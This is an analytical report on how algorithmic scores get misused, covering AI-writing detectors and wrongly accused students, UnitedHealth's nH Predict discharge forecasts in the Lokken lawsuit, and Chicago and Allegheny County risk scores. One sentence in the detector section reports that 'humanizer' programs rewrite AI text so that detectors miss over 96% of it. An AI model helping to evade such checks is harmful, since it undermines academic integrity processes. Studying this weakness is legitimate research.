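Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written essays, the share of its flags that are correct (its positive predictive value) depends on how many students use AI. Suppose the detector also flags 85% of AI-written essays, and a university uses it to check 10,000 essays.

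| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 90 | About 10% |
| 2% | 170 | 98 | About 37% |
| 0.2% | 17 | About 100 | About 85% |

If one essay in ten is AI-written, 90 of the 940 flags are false. If one in fifty is AI-written, 98 of the 268 flags are false. The report looks the same in both cases, so a lecturer can't tell from the score alone how much to trust it.

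The first row is probably closest to today's unsupervised coursework. According to Turnitin figures reported in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026), 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text. These figures come from the detector, so they include its mistakes, and some of the assignments presumably allowed AI. The last row might describe essays that students typed in a supervised room, where a flag would usually be a false alarm.

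The error rate can also differ from class to class. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written essays in a particular subject, 450 of its 1,300 flags per 10,000 essays would be false, even if one essay in ten were AI-written.

The 1% is also an average over documents, not students. A student who submits 30 essays would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the mistakes were random. They probably aren't, because people tend to keep the same style from one essay to the next. The detector would then wrongly flag fewer students, but some of them repeatedly. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a case from the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales in which the same detector had flagged an autistic student's work twice. Both times the university eventually accepted that the student had written it.

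### What recent tests found

Critics of AI-writing detectors often cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still used the figure as evidence in November 2026, but it is better treated as a historical result than as a measure of current detectors. The detectors in that study tended to flag simple, predictable wording. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren, and that they flagged fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT had improved the vocabulary.

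Turnitin objected that the essays were all under 150 words and that the study had not included its detector. It ran its own test and found no significant difference between native and second-language writers for texts of at least 300 words, with error rates slightly above 1% for both. The gap was wider for shorter texts. Most of the second-language texts were short writing tasks that resembled school essays, so the test is weaker evidence about dissertations and long university essays.

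The better detectors now seem to make few mistakes on purely human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any, although with so few texts the true error rate could be close to 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low error rates for the same two products on university application essays written before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted texts labelled "mixed" and lower-confidence results. A university can therefore sharply raise a detector's error rate by the results it chooses to count as flags.

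Other detectors are far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available ones on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing company, which employs one of the researchers. On texts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' error rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor. One detector wrongly flagged 17% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions, while another flagged 20% of the originals and 27% of the edited versions. Humans had written both versions, so these detectors were reacting to style.

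The bias against simple vocabulary may have reversed in some products. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with longer, more academic words tended to get higher AI scores, although they pooled human and AI texts in that analysis. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those researchers may have used AI, so the flags were not necessarily wrong, but a theology lecturer should not assume that an error rate measured on chemistry papers applies to theology papers.

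Detectors are more likely to flag a person's writing if AI has polished it. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They then ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten texts. A student who uses AI to polish an essay is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then runs it through a humanizer. The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, though, and some universities would consider it cheating too.

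Neither Karr and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested Turnitin. *SiBot* did, but with only one fully AI-written answer, which Turnitin scored at 49%, and one human-written answer, which it scored at 0%. This is too little evidence to show how accurate Turnitin usually is.

### The Newby case

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay that he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's AI detector scored it 100%. His professor marked it zero and reported him for using AI. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university's academic integrity officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The officer later rejected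 his appeal.

The day after that decision, the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to decide for themselves, and encouraged him to object again. The office had apparently treated the professor's report as the judgement instead of judging the evidence itself.

In January 2026 a New York judge annulled the decision and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. She also faulted the university for ignoring the other detectors' results, denying Newby an adviser and having the same officer decide the case and the appeal.

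The judge made no finding about Turnitin's accuracy or about who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. Newsday reported that Adelphi had defended the software in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and argued that the professor had also considered the essay's content. The parents' results were no easier to check than Turnitin's. Still, when three detectors give the same essay 100%, 0% and 0%, a university has good reason to look for other evidence.

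### Switching the detector off

Australian Catholic University had similar problems on a much larger scale. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That fraction doesn't measure the detector's error rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and a university may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence.

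One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student whose essay scored 84% asked for more evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

The university said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. Bergin found that staff had regularly relied on it alone, and that officials had asked students for their notes and internet search histories. Both accounts could be true if staff opened cases because of a score and then expected students to supply the other evidence. The university switched the detector off on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025).

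The University of Waterloo in Canada also stopped using the detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. Washington State University followed in February. In its memo to staff, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) calculates that a 1% error rate would have meant almost 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work checked in autumn 2024. That is slightly too high, because the rate applies only to work students wrote themselves, but the true number would probably still be over a thousand.

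Universities sometimes cancel detectors for reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University let its contract lapse because of new terms, according to its page *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne still sees significant benefits in the software but tells staff to take its limitations into account.

### One signal among several, or none

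People who want to keep detectors can point out that lecturers will have suspicions even without them. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human readers gave a definite verdict on 18 human-written texts and wrongly attributed 13 of them to AI. The sample is tiny, and according to the Washington State memo, people who use AI regularly do much better. But a university that switches off its detector may be left with only its lecturers' hunches. Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and letting the student challenge the detector's reliability.

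Critics reply that even a lead can do harm. The nursing student's case ended in her favour, but too late to help her find a job. A flag can also change how people interpret what they find next. In another of the ombudsman's cases, a student said they had used Google to look up synonyms because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The score probably led the panel to mistake an innocent explanation for a confession, much as a face match can make a line-up look like confirmation.

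Independent evidence would reduce the risk of wrongly accusing a student. An honest student whose style resembles AI's is unlikely to cite books that don't exist, and can usually produce drafts or explain the argument. A second detector adds much weaker evidence, because an essay wrongly flagged by one detector is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. Some critics would go further and replace unsupervised essays with staged drafts and oral exams, which would make detectors largely unnecessary. Aformeziem acknowledges that these alternatives take more staff time per student, and that universities turned to detection partly for this reason.

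Using a detector seems defensible if a flag leads to something quick and harmless, such as a ten-minute conversation about the essay. It is much harder to defend if a flag automatically puts a student's results on hold, or if the university allows students to polish their work with AI, since the detector can't reliably tell permitted help from cheating.

### A warning beside a number

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* still warns that the model "may not always be accurate" and should not be the sole basis for adverse action. Universities' experience suggests that this warning isn't enough. Washington State had its own rule against relying only on a detector, but a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. In Melbourne, the student union's advisers told Farrago,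 a student magazine, that many early accusations had also relied on the score alone, but that training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters.

The warning had some use, because a student could cite it and hearing boards could enforce the rule behind it, but it took effect only after somebody had made an accusation. The word "sole" has the same weakness as "solely" in the Jacksonville Beach police order on face recognition. A lecturer could comply by citing an odd style alongside the detector's percentage.

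For scores under 20%, Turnitin first added an asterisk as a warning and then removed the number. There is some reason to remove it for higher scores too. They are more reliable, but people act on them more readily and can easily read a percentage as a probability. Turnitin could keep the highlighted sentences and replace "40%" with "24 of 60 sentences", which contains the same information and is much harder to mistake for the chance that a student cheated. It could also require lecturers to record other evidence before downloading a report for a misconduct case. Neither change would prevent false positives, but the second would make lecturers look for other evidence before accusing a student.

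## Length-of-stay prediction: an estimate allegedly used to end care

A forecast can come true because people act on it, unlike a face match or a detector's score, which is about something that has already happened and can be contradicted by later evidence. If software predicts that a patient will leave a nursing home after 17 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17, the patient may well go home that day, and the forecast will look accurate.

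Patients accuse UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, of using a program called nH Predict in roughly this way. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed the program. The patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). UnitedHealth denies the accusation, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

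### What nH Predict estimates

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans. After a hospital stay, these plans cover care in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive daily nursing or therapy while they recover.

According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates the length of stay and a target discharge date. The complaint takes this description from the health news site STAT. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the program estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help they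 will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

Such a forecast is useful for planning a patient's discharge. If the patient will probably go home in about two and a half weeks, someone can order a walking frame and arrange home care in time.

### Why a central estimate makes a bad limit

Suppose the database contains 100 earlier patients who closely resemble a new one. The numbers below are invented.

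| Days of care needed | Patients | Average in this group | Days unpaid if coverage ends after day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 to 17 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| 18 to 24 | 24 | 21 | 96 |
| 25 to 34 | 15 | 29 | 180 |
| 35 or more | 11 | 50 | 363 |
| All | 100 | About 21 | 639 |

The median is 17 days, so half the patients needed longer. That is true of any median, however good the data. A few very long stays raise the average to about 21 days, but a limit of 21 days would still be too short for at least 26 of the 100 patients.

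When staff use the forecast for planning, its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. They don't when an insurer uses it as a limit, because patients who recover quickly go home early anyway, while those who recover slowly lose the rest of their care. In the example, the insurer would not pay for 639 of the 2,069 days that patients needed, or about 31%.

The forecast also goes out of date during the stay. Any patient who still needs care after day 17 is in the slower half, and 26 of those 50 patients need at least eight more days. The original estimate is therefore least useful on the day an insurer would apply it as a limit.

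Records show how long patients stayed, which may be less time than they needed if an insurer stopped paying. If a developer keeps adding shortened stays to its database, the forecasts will get shorter too, and later cuts will look normal. The court filings don't show that this happened with nH Predict, but any developer of such a tool should check for it.

### The alleged 1% target

Citing STAT's reporting, the patients allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the number of days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth Group denies both the target and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class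 Action Complaint* (2026).

If the target existed, it matters a lot how managers applied it. One per cent of 17 days is about four hours, so nobody could meet the target for each patient without fitting the stay to the forecast. Managers might instead have applied it to the average stay of an employee's patients. Even if the forecast was exactly the average in the example, about 21 days, and every patient got the care they needed, the average for 100 patients would fall within 1% of the forecast only about one time in eight, because patients' needs vary so much. It would take more than 13,000 patients for the average to be that close 19 times out of 20.

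A whole company with excellent forecasts could therefore meet such a target without adjusting patients' stays, but an individual employee who met it month after month would almost certainly be adjusting them.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid and says physicians make every decision to deny care. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, review ongoing stays. They can approve more care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is still medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them physicians. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, according to the company, doesn't rely on nH Predict.

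Under those criteria, the patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only a skilled nursing facility can provide. How long similar patients stayed is irrelevant.

However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. So by the company's own account, the forecast influences when someone considers ending coverage. A short forecast could lead to an earlier review, even if the physician never saw the forecast. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires regular assessments.

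Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that he had the fractures and that it didn't cover the later care, but denies that nH Predict played any part in that decision.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, by the patients' lawyers (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026), lists eleven denials. One patient was allegedly refused any post-acute care, and the other ten denials came after roughly 8 to 19 days of care. The lawyers call the stories "remarkably similar", but the similarity is weak evidence of what caused the denials, because the lawyers chose the cases and people recovering from similar injuries may be ready to leave care at similar times.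 Comparing the date of each denial with the date nH Predict had forecast for that patient would be more informative.

Even that comparison could mislead. Insurers issue denials when they review care, so if coordinators schedule reviews around the forecast date, denials will cluster there even if no one treats the forecast as a limit.

### What the court has ordered

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether they did. It will not decide whether the patients needed more care and may never have to decide how accurate nH Predict is.

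On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ruled on which documents the company must hand over. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth has to produce:

- its policies for deciding these claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents about what nH Predict was for and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
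- any savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care;
- its internal AI Review Board's documents about the program;
- the names of the staff who decided to end coverage for a sample of 300 patients.

Elkins refused to order the release of nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, which she did not consider relevant to a contract dispute. Without these, the patients' lawyers will find it much harder to test the forecasts, though they should still be able to find out whether managers tied anyone's pay to them.

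UnitedHealth missed the first deadline, and Elkins gave it until 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the lawyers until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date.

Those dates may have slipped. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) says that on 1 September Elkins postponed one of the patients' deadlines by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. She also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the patients want compensation partly for premiums they say were too high for the service they got. Their lawyers had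 argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised the defence far too late.

### The "90% error rate"

The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the first paragraph of the complaint. The plaintiffs later explain that the figure means more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, but they give no source beyond "information and belief". UnitedHealth says the figure appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

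Even if the figure is correct, it is only the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. Suppose nH Predict produces forecasts for 1,000 patients, the insurer ends coverage early for 100 of them, 12 of those appeal, and 10 win. The reversal rate is 83%, but we know of a mistake in only 10% of the denials and 1% of all the cases. We don't know how many of the 88 unappealed denials were right, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 10%, if all 88 were right, to 98%, if none were.

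It isn't clear whether the reversal rate among people who appeal is too high or too low as an estimate for everyone. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make it too high. But the sickest patients, and those without relatives to help them, may be least able to appeal even when they have a strong case.

An appeal can also reverse a denial for reasons other than an error by nH Predict. The facility may have sent better records for the appeal, or the first reviewer may have applied Medicare's criteria too strictly. Forecasting 17 days for a patient who turns out to need 25 is an ordinary error, but stopping payment on day 17 is a serious mistake. Finding the program's error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the care that all patients needed, including those whose coverage wasn't cut short.

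The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, is also doubtful. Its footnote cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

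These numbers are a better basis for criticism than the 90%. They mean that insurers reversed about one in ten of all their denials, more than 300,000 in one year. But the numbers cover every kind of care and every insurer, so they can't show how nH Predict performed.

Inspectors can avoid the bias of counting only appealed denials by checking a random sample of all denials. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a 2022 report, using denials from one week in June 2019. Physicians and coding experts found that 13% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused met Medicare's coverage rules. UnitedHealth hadn't yet started using nH Predict, so this figure can't be used to judge the program either. But it shows that the share of appealed denials that are reversed can be very different from the share of all denials that are wrong.

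A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. When second reviewers disagree with most of the decisions they see, the first reviewers may be missing records or misapplying the rules. An insurer can find out which by reading a few hundred files.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS) handled post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for this care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

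Riebel and colleagues treat the increase as confirmation that naviHealth and nH Predict caused denials to surge. The timing fits, since naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as software, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same years. So although the increase is good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, it is much weaker evidence that the forecasts were the reason.

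The Senate's rates also include requests for prior authorisation (approval in advance), while most of the denials in the lawsuit ended a stay that had already begun. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation. It adds that coordinators have not used the program for any part of those reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they did use it in some way during the years the Senate staff examined.

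Elkins cited the Senate report to explain why documents from before 2019 and documents about government investigations were relevant. The older documents could help separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes, particularly if they show how reviewers handled similar patients without it.

### Medicare's rule on algorithms

In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage insurers. Since January 2024, these insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. They may not rely on an algorithm that leaves these out.

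In February 2024 CMS sent insurers a memo about almost exactly the situation in the lawsuit, telling them that they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending it. Before sending a notice that coverage will end, the insurer has to reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify for that level of care.

The word "alone" resembles "solely" in the Jacksonville Beach police's order on face recognition, but CMS closed much of the loophole by specifying what other evidence an insurer needs. A second forecast or a coordinator's general impression wouldn't be enough. The rule doesn't prevent managers from basing targets on forecasts or coordinators from scheduling reviews around them. A physician who knows the predicted date could also decide a borderline case to match it and still write an acceptable note.

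The rule came too late for most of the patients in the lawsuit, whose denials date from 2022 to March 2024.

### Ranges, targets, audits and appeals

The easiest change would be to show a range instead of a date. For the invented patients, the screen could show "about half of similar patients needed 11 to 24 days, and one in ten needed 35 or more". That would make it harder to treat day 17 as a natural end. An insurer could still adopt the top or bottom of the range as a limit, so the screen should also show an updated forecast for patients still there after two weeks. Staff would still need a provisional date for planning, but they could get one that coverage reviewers don't see.

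Giving a range instead of a single number would do little if managers still set targets for matching the forecast. Employees whose pay or job security depended on matching it would soon aim for the middle of the range. A ban on such targets is therefore probably the more important measure, and compliance is fairly easy to check from pay and performance records. The ban would also have to cover substitutes such as a target for the average length of stay, which would put much the same pressure on staff without any reference to nH Predict.

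An audit could reveal whether forecasts influence decisions despite a ban. The insurer could schedule a random selection of reviews without using the forecast, then compare how often physicians ended care in those reviews and in the others, for patients in similar condition. Counting denials near the predicted date wouldn't be enough, because reviews also tend to cluster around that date. The insurer could also have independent clinicians examine a random sample of denials, as the inspector general did, which would include patients who never appealed.

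Making appeals easier would help patients sooner than an audit would. A patient in a skilled nursing facility receives a short notice, usually two days before coverage ends. UnitedHealth says that a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals. The patient therefore has to decide whether to appeal before learning the reasons for the decision. Insurers could include the explanation and any length-of-stay forecast with the first notice.

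The two sides disagree about whether patients can see the forecasts now. The complaint alleges that employees refuse requests for them, saying they are proprietary. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, says it shares the forecasts with caregivers and the facilities providing care.

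Appeals have limits, though. The complaint also alleges that after a patient wins, UnitedHealth immediately asks for new medical records and starts the process again. The company denies this, but a successful appeal would not prevent it. A frail patient might win twice and give up the third time. An insurer could address this by waiting a minimum period after a reversal before reviewing the case again, unless the patient's condition had clearly changed.

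### When the insurer owns the developer

A developer that sells software to an insurer normally controls the display, the documentation and the terms of the contract. It can show a range of dates instead of a single date, record who opened each forecast, and use the contract to forbid the insurer from using forecasts as staff targets. The insurer controls pay, reviews and its own appeals process, and the developer may never find out how the insurer handles them.

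naviHealth doesn't fit this division. It built nH Predict, but it also employs the coordinators who use it and the physicians who deny care, so it could adopt nearly all of these measures itself. It can also compare its forecasts with denials and appeals, which an outside supplier would struggle to do. It would therefore be hard for naviHealth to argue that it couldn't have foreseen how people would use the forecasts.

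On the other hand, an independent developer can threaten to end a contract, while a subsidiary like naviHealth can hardly refuse to supply its owner, UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth also benefits financially from shorter stays, at least if patients don't end up back in hospital. naviHealth has more room to set conditions for the other insurers it serves. According to Potter, those insurers have included Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit.

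Some of the checks therefore have to come from outside the company. Independent organisations under contract to Medicare already hear appeals when an insurer ends a stay. Since 2025 they have also heard appeals that patients file late, which used to go back to the insurer. The Senate staff recommended that CMS collect denial rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates rise sharply, and make sure that predictive software doesn't unduly influence the people who review claims.

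## Risk scores in Chicago and Allegheny County: confining a score to one use

Restricting who sees a result is one of the simplest ways to prevent repurposing, the use of a result for other decisions. For example, an insurer's reviewers can't treat a predicted discharge date as a limit if they never see it. Two public agencies in the United States took opposite approaches. The Chicago Police Department let all its officers look up a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, shows its child welfare score only to the staff who decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate.

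### A list without instructions

In 2012 the Chicago police began using risk models built for them by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The department presented the best known model, the Strategic Subject List, as a way to reach people before a shooting and offer them help or a warning.

The version of the list that Chicago police piloted in 2013 estimated people's risk of being murdered, not of committing murder. It counted each person's links to homicide victims through past arrests. If police had arrested Ann together with Bob, and Bob later became a homicide victim, Ann had a first-degree link to Bob. If they had also arrested Carl with Ann, Carl had a second-degree link to Bob. The model added up the links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk more and more steeply as the total grew. For some people with many links, the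 estimate was thousands of times higher than for the general public. This was probably a quirk of the formula, so the list capped the figure at "500+".

In March 2013 the department released a list of 426 people to its district commanders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed the meetings at which commanders answered for their results. In more than two-thirds of the presentations they observed, nobody mentioned the list.

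The department considered the people on the list "persons of interest" and told commanders to act on the list, but left them to decide how. Most commanders told officers to make contact with the people listed, by visiting them at home or approaching them after a chance sighting. One district's commander visited people with someone from a charity that arranged services for former offenders. Elsewhere, the researchers found "no practical direction about what to do" with the people listed.

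### What happened to the people on it

The department would not choose people for the list at random, which would have made the evaluation much easier. But some people with similar scores were not on the list, partly because each district had its own top 20 and partly because officials had edited the names, so the researchers could use unlisted people as a comparison. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests and previous contact with the police. The listed people still had somewhat higher scores, so the researchers also adjusted for that.

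Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone became the victim of a shooting or a homicide. Chicago's monthly homicides fell by about four when the list began, but the researchers found similar falls when they pretended it had started in earlier months, so the drop was probably part of an existing trend.

The list did seem to affect arrests. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as people in the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on only nine arrests of listed people, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Listed people also had more contact with the police, but that did not explain the extra arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

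If that is right, a list of likely victims became a list of suspects within a year. The researchers found no sign that the listed people had committed more shootings, but couldn't completely rule it out. They also noted that the list may have helped the police catch guilty people. But only about 2% of the people on the list were arrested for a shooting that year, so being on it was very weak evidence that someone had committed one.

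It was also easy to exaggerate the risk of being killed. Saunders and colleagues calculated that people on the list were 233 times as likely to become homicide victims as the average Chicago resident, but only three of the 426 were killed, or seven in a thousand. Commanders would probably treat people on the list very differently depending on which of these figures they heard.

### From 426 names to almost 400,000

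The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The later models estimated whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. They covered everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, including people whose only offence was minor and non-violent. People with a gunshot wound but no arrest record got no score, although some of them may have needed help more.

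All sworn officers could look up the scores, whether or not their work required it, and nobody monitored how officers used them. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports, where anyone with access to the reports could see them. The department used the scores to help choose people for its programme of warnings and social services, but commanders could also use them to help select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

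The sheriff's office had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, and the police sometimes sent them to county prosecutors with defendants' records, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether a victim or an offender had a score. People at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores.

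Police officers misread the scores too. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed members. Several senior officers believed the scores were only for the programme of warnings and services, although written orders allowed other uses.

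The scores were also often out of date. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so somebody who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years could still have a high score. The models also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. A person who received a warning because of such a score could face harsher charges if arrested again, so even the programme that offered help could leave someone worse off.

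The police stopped using the models on 1 November 2019, a month after their federal funding ended. RAND had evaluated only the first version, and by the time it published the results, the department was using the fifth. The inspector general recommended removing the scores from police databases and ensuring outside agencies could no longer see them. In its response, the ACLU of Illinois argued that the department should never have used the models at all.

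### How Allegheny County confined its score

Allegheny County began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener collects the details and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool matters mainly for other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

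The software draws on county records, including child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records, and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees the highest score in the household. Since late 2018 the score has estimated only how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. In research before the launch, about half of the highest-scoring children in cases the county investigated went into foster care within two years, compared with about 1% of the lowest-scoring, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain.

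The county put the first version's accuracy at 70%, which is also easy to misread as the share of predictions that were right. It means that if you picked at random one child who later went into care and one who didn't, the one who went into care would have the higher score about 70% of the time. The second version reached 76%.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the tool's ethics review and the restrictions on its scores. Before the launch, a philosopher and a professor of child and family studies, both from outside the county, reviewed the tool's ethics. They approved it mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Only call screeners and their supervisors may see the score, not investigators or courts. The county recalculates a child's score as the records change rather than assigning it permanently.

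Supervisors can also overrule the tool. The first version labelled the highest scores "mandatory", but a supervisor could still record a reason and decline to investigate. In the two years that version was in use, the county investigated 61% of reports with a "mandatory" score and 31% of those with a low one.

Since the second version, the screen has shown a message instead of a number for some very high and very low scores. "High-risk protocol" means the default is to investigate, and "low-risk protocol" means the default is not to, though supervisors can change either. Nobody can mistake these messages for a percentage, but a default may influence people more than a number would. The county has also widened the low-risk category. In 2019 it covered families with a score under 11 and no child younger than 12. By 2024 the limits were a score of 12 and no child younger than 7.

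The county hid the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. An investigator who had seen a score of 20 might interpret an untidy kitchen as a sign of danger, much as a face match can influence how police interpret what they find next. Because the model predicts removals, a score that influenced investigators or judges could also help make its own prediction come true, as the length-of-stay forecasts allegedly did.

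This protection is partial because the score influences which families the county investigates, and a judge is unlikely to remove a child without an investigation.

### When the scores were wrong

In the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to show some incorrect scores, which made it possible to check whether screeners followed them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. The decisions matched the correct scores more closely, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

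This was possible because screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. If the software left out a parent's earlier cases and showed a score of 6 instead of 16, a screener who had read the file would still know about those cases.

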